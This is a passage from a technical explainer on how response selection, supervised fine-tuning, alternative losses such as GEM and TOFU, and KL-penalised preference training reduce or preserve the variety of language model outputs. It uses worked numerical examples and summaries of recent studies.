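Suppose the target is the joke model, which has a collision probability of 0.30. Two training runs on different samples produce models with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1. Their collision probabilities are 0.52 and 0.36, which average 0.44, or 0.14 above the target. The average model is 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, and its errors are +0.1 on puns and −0.1 on anecdotes. The gap of 0.14 is the sum of the variance, 0.08, the squared bias, 0.02, and the alignment, 2 × (0.4 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.04. More than half of the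 gap therefore comes from differences between the samples.

Variance and squared bias can't be negative, so they can only increase repetition. Alignment can be negative, in which case it reduces repetition. If the average model were 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, the squared bias would still be 0.02 but the alignment would be −0.06. If the variance were below 0.04, the models would then be more varied on average than the target. Fine-tuning on a limited sample therefore does not always cause narrowing.

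Variance is largest in small sets. In the extreme case, a model copies its training set and gives each of m sampled responses a probability of 1/m. Its average collision probability is then C + (1 − C)/m, where C is the target's collision probability. For the joke model, C is 0.30, so the average is 1 with one response, 0.65 with two, 0.48 with four and 0.37 with ten. Real models also learn from similar prompts, so training on one response per prompt does not usually leave them with a single answer.

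Skobelev and colleagues measured the three parts in artificial languages whose exact probabilities they knew. For each of two languages, they trained 100 small models at each of 100 sample sizes. The models for one language had first learned to favor a few common tokens. With 500 training sequences, these models repeated themselves about 4.5 times as often as the language did, and variance accounted for the whole excess. The models for the other language started from random weights. At the smallest sample sizes, these models were more varied than the language because negative alignment outweighed the other two parts.

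They then fine-tuned the four models from their survey study on people's actual answers. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Before training, one model, Qwen3.5-2B, had almost exactly the human amount of variety on the US General Social Survey, with a collision ratio of 0.99. Training on a small sample raised its ratio to 2.22, which means it lost more than half of its effective variety, but more data restored it. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. With the full training sets, the median ratios were between 0.99 and 1.02, or between 1.01 and 1.05 when compared with the answers of people held out of training.

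The result was similar for programs. The researchers trained the same models on programs from CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming tasks, and compared the structure of the models' programs with that of accepted human solutions. Before training, two models' programs were too varied and the other two models' were too repetitive. Training moved all four towards the human level. The comparison covered only programs that Python could parse.

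*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), another survey study, compared SFT and DPO using data from the same pool of respondents. SFT barely changed the variance of a model's answers, while DPO reduced it substantially. SFT on a broad sample of human answers therefore need not make a model's answers less varied, although another method may do so with data from the same people.

These results fit the square-root bound from the previous section, which requires the collision gap to shrink to zero as the divergence from the target does. The bound is weak for long responses, however, because divergence adds up over tokens. An average of 0.01 per token reaches 1 after 100 tokens, and the bound then allows any collision gap.

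The number 3,000 is not a general rule either. Each survey example was a choice among a few listed answers, while a story or an explanation has many more possible modes. The targets in these experiments were also varied to begin with, because nobody had filtered the survey answers by quality and the programs only had to be accepted.

Adding more preferred responses of the same kind can help a model fit the set more closely, but it doesn't restore the variety that selection removed. In the joke example, best-of-4 selection raises the collision probability from 0.30 to 0.77, and more data brings the model closer to 0.77. The gap of 0.47 due to selection is the same whether the set has a thousand jokes or a million. Skobelev and colleagues make the same distinction for preference training, where part of the gap comes from imperfect fitting and can shrink with more data, while the rest comes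 from the training objective and can remain.

### Two teachers or many sources: the Olmo 3 study

Karouzos and colleagues studied the Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the training data and a checkpoint from every stage. They tested 13 checkpoints, all with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and contested questions of value. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt, and their main measure of variety was mean embedding distance.

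The checkpoints come from three lines of training that start from the same base model. In the Think line, SFT used about 2.3 million worked solutions from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. In the Instruct line, SFT used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. In the third line, RL-Zero, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

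| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (two teachers) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (many sources) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, most of the loss of variety came from SFT, before any training on preference pairs. DPO then removed little, but there was little variety left to remove, so the small loss does not show that its pairs were harmless. The Instruct line entered DPO with more variety and lost more of it there, and the two lines ended with about the same amount. The wider range of sources was associated with a smaller loss during SFT, but the finished model was no more varied.

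The comparison between the two datasets does not isolate the effect of adding a teacher. The Instruct line started SFT from the Think line's post-SFT model rather than from the base model. It had therefore already lost 62% of its variety and then regained part of it, and nobody knows what the same data would have done to the base model. The Instruct data also left out the reasoning and added examples of function calling, so the number of sources was not the only difference. Variety did change along with the training data, which fits the idea that two related teachers make a narrow target.

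RL-Zero kept most of its variety but improved less. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its six checkpoints solved between 50% and 61% on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for the finished Instruct model and 93% for the finished Think model. An AI judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time, but preferred those of the finished Instruct and Think models 97% of the time. RL-Zero's variety also depended on the type of reward. Training with rewards for following instructions kept 99% of it on average, and training with rewards for working code kept 88%.

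Some of the lost variety consisted of incorrect responses. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, 57% to 64% of the loss remained on mathematics and 38% on MBPP, a second set of programming problems. Both results lie between the extremes of IFEval and HumanEval in the previous section.

Losing variety among correct answers weakens majority voting, in which a program samples several answers and takes the most common one. Voting over 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score from 56% to 80%. It raised the Think model's score by only 0.4 points, but that model already scored 93%, so it had little room to improve.

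A fairer comparison is between an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off. Both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first try. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, and voting raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and switching this off also tested whether the format itself had made the answers alike. Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty block of reasoning so that the models answered directly. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 18 points and the variety of the answers did not change. On HumanEval, accuracy fell by 32 points and variety fell too. The researchers conclude that the narrowing lies in the weights, not in the format.

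Their own scores show an exception for summaries, however. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarize, variety doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it also rose on the two sets of news articles. But the summaries got worse. On TL;DR, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's summary to the reference summary fell from 38% to 13%. Some of the recovered variety may therefore come from poor summaries. The evidence that the narrowing is in the weights is strong for mathematics and programs but weaker for summaries.

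### Repeated selection in Llama 2

Developers often select responses, train on them, sample from the new model and select again. If the model reproduces each round's training set perfectly, two rounds of best-of-4 selection equal one round of best-of-16, because each response in the second round has already beaten three others. In the joke example, the share of responses other than puns falls to 13% after the first round and to 0.03% after the second.

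*Llama 2* (2023) reports a related problem. Meta trained successive versions of its chat model on the previous version's best responses, as scored by its reward models. The third version, which used only samples from the second, was better overall but worse than earlier versions at writing lines that rhyme. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier rounds to the training set, and reported that this brought considerable improvement and dealt with the problem.

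The report gives no figures for the loss or the recovery, and Meta noticed the loss by reading poems. The report treats the loss as forgetting but does not establish what caused it. The decline in rhyming is a loss of skill and does not show that the poems had become more alike. Narrow selection could still explain the decline, because a set built only from the latest model's preferred responses may contain few good rhymes.

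Keeping data from earlier rounds slows the compounding in the joke example. If half of the second training set comes from the first round, 6.5% of the jokes are something other than puns, compared with 0.03% if none of it does.

### Choices for a small budget

Suppose a developer can score 4,000 responses, and every prompt has the joke model's four kinds of answer, A, B, C and D, rated 4, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares several ways to divide the 4,000 scores.

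| Selection rule | Responses kept | Effective modes | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 4,000 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| Best of 4, for 1,000 prompts | 1,000 | 1.29 | 3.86 |
| Best 2 of 4, for 1,000 prompts | 2,000 | 1.80 | 3.65 |
| Best of 2, for 2,000 prompts | 2,000 | 2.04 | 3.54 |
| Four samples, drop every D | 3,600 | 2.79 | 3.22 |
| Four samples, drop every D, keep one of each other kind | about 2,220 | 2.93 | 3.13 |

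The right selection rule depends on what the ratings mean. If A is correct and the others are wrong, best-of-4 selection removes errors, and the narrow set is good. If A, B and C are all good jokes and raters only slightly prefer puns, dropping only D is better. A developer can tell which case applies by reading a sample of the rejected responses, and can calculate the set's effective number of modes before training.

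Researchers select samples for other generative models in a similar way. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) keeps the K highest-scoring of M samples, and a smaller K favors high scores more strongly. In its experiments on generating molecules, it also removes duplicates to avoid mode collapse. For language models, the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which keeps rare but high-quality responses.

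Keeping two or three good responses per prompt, each of a different kind, gives the model direct evidence that the prompt has more than one answer. The copying example suggests that the first few additions help most, since the collision probability falls from 1 to 0.65 with the second response, but only from 0.48 to 0.37 between the fourth and the tenth. However, a set of fixed size then covers fewer prompts. None of the experiments above compares adding responses per prompt with adding prompts at the same total size, so the best number is uncertain.

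Adding sources increases variety only if the sources differ. Suppose one source writes 90% puns and 10% knock-knock jokes, and another writes 90% anecdotes and 10% knock-knock jokes. Each has 1.22 effective modes, but an equal mixture has 2.41. If both sources wrote 90% puns and 10% knock-knock jokes, the mixture would still have 1.22. This may be why two teachers did so little for the variety of Olmo 3's Think line, since Karouzos and colleagues note that the two came from related lines of training. They recommend using several models with different training when variety matters.

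Wrong labels also matter more in a small set. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five public DPO datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one in only 70% to 80% of pairs. They then built a filtered mixture of the five datasets, which was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and gave better results on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure the variety of responses to one prompt. Keeping only the pairs in which a reward model scores the chosen response higher could also strengthen that model's preferences, so it makes sense to compare the share of each mode before and after filtering.

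When selection runs over several rounds, the simplest precaution is to save and reuse the good responses from every round. Reusing them requires no new sampling, and they may contain modes that the newest model no longer produces. The sampling temperature may also need to change. For a Llama 2 chat model that had been through RLHF, Meta found that the best of 10 to 100 samples scored highest at temperatures between 1.2 and 1.3, and *Llama 2* recommends readjusting the temperature as training proceeds.

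## Fitting the chosen responses by supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the chosen responses token by token. How much variety the model loses at this stage depends on the responses, how often training repeats them, and the loss function.

### One step of cross-entropy training

A language model first computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

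p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_k).

If the target is token i, the cross-entropy loss is −ln p_i, which equals −z_i + ln Σ exp(z_k). Its derivative with respect to z_j is p_j − q_j, where q_j is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. Training moves against the derivative, so a step of size η changes each logit by

η × (q_j − p_j),

the target probability minus the predicted one.

Suppose each kind of joke is a single token, the target is a pun (A), and the step size is 1. The four logits change by +0.6, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. Multiplying each old probability by the exponential of the change in its logit gives 0.73, 0.22, 0.16 and 0.09, and dividing by their sum gives 0.60, 0.18, 0.14 and 0.08. The effective number of modes falls from 3.33 to 2.36 in one step. The table shows later steps of the same training.

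| Steps towards A | A | B | C | D | Effective modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 2.36 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 1.81 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.16 |

In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this update as a flow of logits from all the other tokens to the target, and find two faults in it. First, it lowers the logits of all the alternatives, including good ones. If the target after "I like" is "coffee", then "tea" becomes less likely too. Second, A's logit keeps rising by 1 − p_A until p_A reaches 1. With one target per prompt, the loss is lowest when the model gives that response a probability of 1. Each epoch, or full pass over the training set, brings the model closer to that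 point, though real steps are much smaller than the one in the example.

When a prompt has several targets, each mode's logit changes on average in proportion to the mode's share of the targets minus its current probability. Training settles when each mode's probability equals its share. If half the targets are puns and half are anecdotes, the model ends with two effective modes. If the targets come from best-of-4 selection, it ends with 1.29 effective modes.

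The effect also reaches prompts outside the training set, because the model uses the same weights for all prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse too much, uses an approximate formula for this from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland. In the formula, the change at a second prompt depends on the logit error at the training prompt and on a kernel, which measures how similarly the two prompts' logits respond to a change in the weights. Suppose the second prompt is "Cheer me up", which is not in the training set. The model starts with the same four probabilities there, and each logit changes half as much as it does at the joke prompt. One training step on the joke prompt then raises the probability of puns at the second prompt from 0.40 to 0.50 and cuts its effective modes to about 2.9. The changes from thousands of examples with the same habits can add up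 to a large one.

### Variety before and after fine-tuning

In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) did an early controlled study of this loss, measuring variety after each stage of training. They measured the spread of next-token probabilities separately from the variety of finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. Their main experiments used fairly small models from one family, Pythia.

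Klypa and Cherednichenko extended the test to six general models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They propose two causes of narrowing. The model may fail to learn rare patterns in the fine-tuning data because common ones dominate training, and it may lose patterns it learned in pretraining.

They used LoRA to train a compressed copy of each model for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with machine-written responses. They then sampled ten responses to each of 100 unfinished stories and 129 short prompts at temperature 1. The table gives Self-BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher means more repetition, and a quality score out of 5 from Llama 3.1 70B. Each cell shows the score before and after SFT.

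| Model | Stories: Self-BLEU | Stories: quality | Short prompts: Self-BLEU | Short prompts: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 11.4 → 22.5 | 3.9 → 4.8 | 12.7 → 44.5 | 3.8 → 4.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 12.3 → 24.5 | 3.7 → 4.8 | 13.9 → 45.0 | 3.8 → 4.3 |
| Pythia-12B | 9.3 → 23.8 | 2.9 → 3.7 | 8.4 → 35.9 | 2.6 → 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5 → 22.6 | 3.5 → 4.7 | 12.2 → 44.5 | 3.5 → 4.2 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 24.9 → 22.3 | 2.9 → 4.6 | 31.5 → 44.9 | 3.8 → 4.1 |
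| Phi-4-14B | 13.8 → 24.8 | 3.4 → 4.8 | 17.6 → 46.6 | 3.9 → 4.2 |

Quality rose in every case, and repetition rose in all but one. A single epoch was enough to reduce variety, so the loss does not require repeated passes over the data.

The researchers repeated the experiment with UltraFeedback, keeping only the highest-scoring response to each prompt and dropping any that scored below 7, which left 57,400 preferred responses. Mistral-12B again lost variety, with its Self-BLEU rising about as much as before, to 26.9 on stories and 45.1 on short prompts. Its quality score rose to 4.4 on stories but stayed at 3.8 on short prompts.

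The before-and-after comparison measures only wording. Klypa and Cherednichenko also ran NoveltyBench, which groups responses by meaning, but only on the fine-tuned models. Most responses were limited to 64 tokens, but the differences between losses were similar at 256 and 512 tokens.

When asked for a funny joke ten times, the fine-tuned Mistral-12B told one about a chicken at a séance four times and one about atoms three times. The other three jokes were all different. The pair estimate described earlier gives a collision probability of 18/90, or 0.20, which corresponds to five effective modes.

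Klypa and Cherednichenko found no evidence of catastrophic forgetting on ARC and MMLU, the two tests of factual knowledge. However, they compared the models trained with other losses to those trained with cross-entropy and did not report scores from before fine-tuning, so the results cannot show whether fine-tuning itself reduced factual knowledge. The results do show that variety can narrow severely with little difference in factual knowledge. Two versions of Mistral-12B had Self-BLEU scores of 44.5 and 21.2 on short prompts, but scored 74.6% and 73.9% on ARC.

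### Changing the loss

The second version of Mistral-12B used a loss called TOFU, which combines two earlier ideas. The first is GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximization), from Li and colleagues. In its simplest form, GEM lowers the probability of only the most likely token, and stops once that token is the target. In the joke example, this rule changes nothing when the target is a pun, because puns are already the most likely.

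The practical version is softer. It replaces the model's probabilities in the gradient with a sharpened copy, p^β, which is proportional to each probability raised to the power 1/β. The change in each logit becomes

η × (q_j − p^β_j).

At β = 0.7, the value Li and colleagues use, the sharpened copy of the joke model has probabilities of 0.46, 0.31, 0.17 and 0.06. A step towards A then leaves 2.46 effective modes, compared with 2.36 under cross-entropy. The difference grows later in training. When A's probability reaches 0.9, its sharpened probability is about 0.97, so little push towards A remains.

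Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM has the same gradient as cross-entropy applied to the sharpened copy. If training reached its optimum, the result would match a model trained with ordinary cross-entropy and sampled at a temperature of 1/β, or 1.43. Real SFT stops well before the optimum, so GEM can produce a different model from ordinary training followed by a higher sampling temperature.

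TOFU's other ingredient is focal loss, which researchers developed for computer vision. It multiplies the cross-entropy loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the target's probability, and this multiplies the gradient by

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p.

With γ = 3, g is 1.29 at p = 0.1, 0.61 at p = 0.4 and 0.004 at p = 0.9. Focal loss therefore gives almost no weight to targets that the model already predicts well and more weight to unlikely ones. TOFU, short for tempered focal loss, applies this weight to the GEM gradient. It calculates g from the original probabilities, because sharpening them first would lower the probabilities of rare targets further and give those targets too much weight.

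Another loss, DFT, does almost the opposite. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) describes it as weighting each target by the probability the model assigns to it, so unlikely targets get little weight.

The table shows how far one step of size 1 raises the target's logit. In the third case, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The last column gives the split each loss would reach after unlimited training on two kinds of response in a 95-to-5 ratio.

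| Loss | Target D, at 0.1 | Target A, at 0.4 | Target A, at 0.9 | Final split from 95/5 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 95/5 |
| GEM (β = 0.7) | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 89/11 |
| Focal loss (γ = 3) | 1.16 | 0.37 | 0.0004 | 69/31 |
| TOFU (γ = 3, β = 0.8) | 1.19 | 0.35 | 0.0002 | 68/32 |
| DFT | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 100/0 |

The last column also shows a risk with focal loss, which protects the rare 5% of responses if they are good but makes them much more common if they are labelling errors. Training for one epoch reduces both effects. DFT removes the rare responses altogether, because the weight it gives them shrinks along with their probability. This fits *PriFT* (2026), which found that DFT left a large fraction of tokens with almost no uncertainty.

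The next table gives Klypa and Cherednichenko's scores for Mistral-12B after training on Alpaca. GEM, focal loss and TOFU all kept more variety than cross-entropy, as expected from their gradients. GEM kept slightly more than focal loss, even though GEM changes the gradient less.

| Loss | Stories: Self-BLEU | Stories: quality | Short prompts: Self-BLEU | Short prompts: quality | ARC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
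| Before fine-tuning | 11.4 | 3.9 | 12.7 | 3.8 | not reported |
| Cross-entropy | 22.5 | 4.8 | 44.5 | 4.2 | 74.6% |
| Focal loss | 16.8 | 4.7 | 29.3 | 4.1 | 76.8% |
| GEM | 14.3 | 4.6 | 27.7 | 4.1 | 76.8% |
| TOFU | 12.7 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 4.0 | 73.9% |
| λ-PR | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 61.6% |

TOFU removed most of the extra repetition but slightly reduced quality. When asked for jokes, the TOFU model seldom repeated itself, but some of the punchlines made no sense, such as one in which a baby corn asks its father, "Where's my Popperma?"

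Klypa and Cherednichenko interpret the gains from GEM and focal loss as support for their two proposed causes, since GEM was meant to reduce forgetting and focal loss to protect rare examples. But both losses also train the model less strongly on targets to which it already assigns high probability. This shared effect could explain why either loss preserves variety, so the experiment does not separate the two causes.

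The λ-PR loss, in the last row of the table, drops targets whose probability is above a cutoff and reweights the rest. It produced the most varied responses of all, but they were much worse than those of the model before fine-tuning. On NoveltyBench, the λ-PR version of Mistral-12B gave 9.5 distinct responses out of ten, compared with 6.6 for cross-entropy, while its utility score fell from 4.3 to 1.3. After λ-PR training on UltraFeedback, OLMo-2-13B scored 0.3% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, so it had probably stopped giving valid answers. One likely reason for the failure is that training no longer reinforces ordinary, predictable words. Because nonsense also scores high on variety, a variety score is useful only alongside a quality score.

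In a larger run, Li and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on UltraFeedback for three epochs, using either GEM or cross-entropy. The average entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with cross-entropy. On HumanEval, both versions solved about a third of the problems on the first try, but with 100 tries the GEM version solved 82.5% and the cross-entropy version 75.5%. Scores on six general tests fell by an average of 0.3 points with GEM and 1.5 with cross-entropy.

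### Encouraging variety only where it helps

Another option is to add a bonus for entropy to the cross-entropy loss. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Staying Curious*, show that this pulls the prediction for every token towards a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, including tokens that make no sense in context. In their mathematics experiments, a small bonus had little effect, a moderate one did not raise the chance of solving a problem in 32 tries, and a large one destabilized training. Applying the bonus only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy worked better. These are often words such as "wait", where the reasoning can branch, whereas names and numbers usually have one right value.

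CurioSFT trains the model to match both the target responses and a slowly updated copy of itself run at a higher temperature. The temperature is higher where the model is uncertain about the next token and close to normal where it is confident. Raising the temperature keeps the tokens in the same order of likelihood, so the extra probability goes mostly to alternatives that were already fairly likely. On mathematics tests, CurioSFT averaged 51.0%, compared with 48.5% for plain SFT and 49.3% for GEM. After further reinforcement learning, it led plain SFT by an average of 5.0 points.

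*SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) adds a penalty of (p − ½)², where p is the target token's probability, but only at positions where the combined probability of the model's two or three most likely tokens is fairly low. In the best setting, the penalty applied to about 30% of positions. At those positions, the size of the gradient on the target's logit becomes (1 − p)²(1 + 2p), which is 0.028 at p = 0.9, compared with 0.10 for cross-entropy. The loss for a single target is still lowest at p = 1, but the model approaches that point more slowly.

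Chen and colleagues tested four losses on a small Llama 3.2 model, then continued training it with reinforcement learning. The table shows the model's Self-BLEU on competition problems after SFT and its average score on eight mathematics tests.

| Loss | Self-BLEU after SFT | Score after SFT | Score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.12 | 22.25 | 35.65 |
| GEM | 38.53 | 20.58 | 32.66 |
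| DFT | 51.26 | 25.43 | 30.95 |
| SED-SFT | 35.57 | 22.04 | 37.71 |

DFT was the most accurate method after SFT but the least accurate after reinforcement learning, which suggests that it left too few alternatives for reinforcement learning to select from. Variety alone does not explain the results, since GEM produced more varied responses than cross-entropy but had lower final accuracy. SED-SFT's lead depends on the share of positions it penalizes. When that share was about 50% or 20%, its final score was within 0.1 points of cross-entropy's. GEM scored higher than cross-entropy in the CurioSFT experiments and lower here, so its effect on mathematics probably depends on the model and data.

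*LP-SFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) protects the alternatives directly by adding a KL penalty that keeps the relative probabilities of the most likely non-target tokens close to the base model's. In the joke example, one cross-entropy step changes the ratio of B, C and D from 3:2:1 to about 2.5:1.8:1, and the penalty counteracts that change. However, it does not limit the target's probability. A model with A at 0.97 and the rest still at 3:2:1 would incur no penalty despite having few effective modes.

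Most of these studies measured wording, token probabilities or the number of problems solved. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined the emotional arcs and openings of stories, which still became less varied under training methods designed to preserve variety. A better Self-BLEU score therefore does not guarantee more varied plots.

### Whether SFT always narrows a model

Standard SFT can increase variety when the training response is rare for the model. In the joke example, if the target is an absurd one-liner (D), one gradient step changes the probabilities to 0.30, 0.25, 0.18 and 0.27, which raises the effective number of modes from 3.33 to 3.88. Klypa and Cherednichenko's conclusion that lost variety is inherent in standard SFT is therefore too strong.

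Experiments have found the same thing. Skobelev and colleagues trained overly repetitive models on enough human answers to bring their variety closer to that of humans. In the Olmo 3 study, Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT on many sources restored a median of 40% of the variety that earlier SFT on two teachers had removed. The one exception in Klypa and Cherednichenko's table, Qwen-3-8B on stories, also started out unusually repetitive. They attribute the repetitiveness to its earlier training, after which it kept producing step-by-step reasoning instead of continuing the story.

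A less clear exception comes from the CurioSFT experiments, where plain SFT raised a mathematics model's average token entropy from 0.15 to 0.31. The training data were long solutions from another model, which may have contained more points where the reasoning could branch. Higher entropy per token does not show that the finished solutions used more methods.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that extra data had the opposite effect. They asked models for stories and labelled eight features of each, such as genre and location. The more closely a model fitted its SFT data, the less varied its stories were, and adding examples reduced variety further. Among released models, variety increased with size for base models but decreased with size for instruction-tuned ones.

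These results do not contradict those of Skobelev and colleagues, because the targets were different. More examples bring a model's variety closer to that of its training set, as with the best-of-4 jokes, and this can increase or decrease variety depending on where the model started. Preferred responses are usually less varied than a base model's outputs, so SFT on them normally reduces variety, but SFT does not inherently do so. Small samples can add more repetition, as the decomposition of the collision gap showed.

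### Signs of over-fitting and what to change first

A model over-fits when it learns details of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. The usual sign is that the loss keeps falling on the training set but starts to rise on held-out examples. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the held-out loss was lowest at about two epochs and then rose, while the score on the trained task stayed level and so gave no sign of over-fitting. In one run, a model's score for following instructions fell from 0.78 before fine-tuning to 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight.

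The held-out examples should come from prompts that are not in the training set. If responses to the same prompt appear in both sets, the held-out ones are near-duplicates of the training ones and make the loss look too low. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), which trains on several solutions to each programming problem, holds out 10% of the problems for this reason. The epoch with the lowest held-out loss was also among the best for pass@100, although the first three epochs differed by little more than a percentage point on that measure.

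A model can have a low held-out loss and still miss some modes. In a graph-search experiment in *The Coverage Principle* (2025), the loss kept falling in the second half of training while the model got worse at the less common type of graph. Held-out responses from a narrow set are also narrow, so the loss on them can't show what variety selection removed.

Falling pass@k is a more direct warning. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports that pass@1 improved during SFT while pass@k rapidly got worse, and that later reinforcement learning did not restore pass@k. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) explains how the two can diverge. A model that always solves the same half of the problems, like the one in the earlier pass@k example, gains nothing from more tries, so a model with a 10% chance of solving each problem on each try overtakes it by the seventh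 try.

For open-ended prompts, it helps to compare the model's effective number of modes with that of its training responses. If the best-of-4 joke set and the model both have 1.29 effective modes, the model has fitted the set well, and the developer needs to change the selection to get more variety. If the set has three effective modes and the model has 1.3, the fitting has reduced the variety. This comparison requires several training responses to the same or very similar prompts.

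The number of epochs is the first setting to change, because comparing different values takes no extra training runs. A developer can save a checkpoint after each epoch, or more often in a short run, and choose the earliest one whose quality is good enough. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* favors fresh examples over more passes over the same ones, and found that four epochs was still not the best choice with a larger set. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, also matters, especially for unrelated skills, as a later section explains.

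If one or two epochs still reduce the variety of the model's responses too much, the next step is to add different kinds of good responses to the same prompts. After that, the loss can be changed. GEM with β between 0.7 and 0.8 is a cautious choice because it changes the gradient less than focal loss or TOFU does, and amplifies mislabelled responses less. Weight decay, a common remedy for over-fitting that pulls the weights towards zero, is unlikely to help. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the model's entropy was 0.41 with weight decay and 0.42 without it.

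## Training on pairs and rewards: why a KL penalty may not keep variety

After supervised fine-tuning, developers often continue with DPO or reinforcement learning. Both discourage the model from moving far from the reference model, whose responses are usually more varied. How much of that variety remains depends on β (the strength of the KL penalty) and on how far apart the rewards are.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

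Suppose a developer wants the distribution p with the highest average reward minus β times its reverse KL divergence from the reference model. The answer is

p*(y) = p_ref(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is called an exponential tilt of the reference model. To see why it is optimal, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log( p*(y)/p_ref(y) ) + β log Z. When this replaces r(y) in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

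β log Z − β KL(p‖p*).

The first term does not depend on p, and the second is zero only when p equals p*. As *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) points out, maximizing reward under the penalty is therefore the same as minimizing the reverse KL divergence from p*.

In the joke example, suppose a reward model scores puns (A) 0.1 above the other three kinds. At β = 0.1, the exponential multiplies the weight of puns by 2.72, from 0.4 to 1.09. Dividing by the new total of 1.69 gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.06, so the effective number of modes falls from 3.33 to 2.15. Halving β to 0.05 squares the multiplier, giving 7.39, and lowers the effective number of modes to 1.42. Doubling all the rewards would have the same effect, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

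At β = 0.02, the optimum has 1.02 effective modes. A model that tells only puns would score 0.1 − 0.02 × 0.92 = 0.0817, compared with 0.0819 for the optimum and 0.04 for the reference model. Even with the penalty, total collapse scores almost as well as the optimum, because the reverse KL divergence of a collapsed model is finite.

The formula also gives the ratio between any two responses:

p*(y₁)/p*(y₂) = p_ref(y₁)/p_ref(y₂) × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β ).

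If two responses have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and their ratio stays the same as in the reference model. Suppose a checker gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0. The reference model solves a problem by a common method 90% of the time, by a rare one 1% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 9%. With a weak penalty, the optimum removes the errors and uses the common method 98.9% of the time and the rare one 1.1%. The ratio is still 90 to 1, whatever the value of β. *SAGE* (2026) describes this as a systematic neglect of rare but correct solutions.

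A weaker penalty can also increase variety if the better response is rare. When absurd one-liners (D) score 0.1 above the rest, the optimum has about 3.8 effective modes at β = 0.1, more than the reference model has. At β = 0.072, one-liners and puns are equally likely. By β = 0.02, one-liners have 94% of the probability and only 1.12 effective modes remain.

### Whether the penalty prevents collapse

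Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, prove that the optimum gives every response a nonzero probability if the reference model does. The exponential is always positive, so multiplying by it cannot turn a positive probability into zero. They conclude that a model trained this way "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

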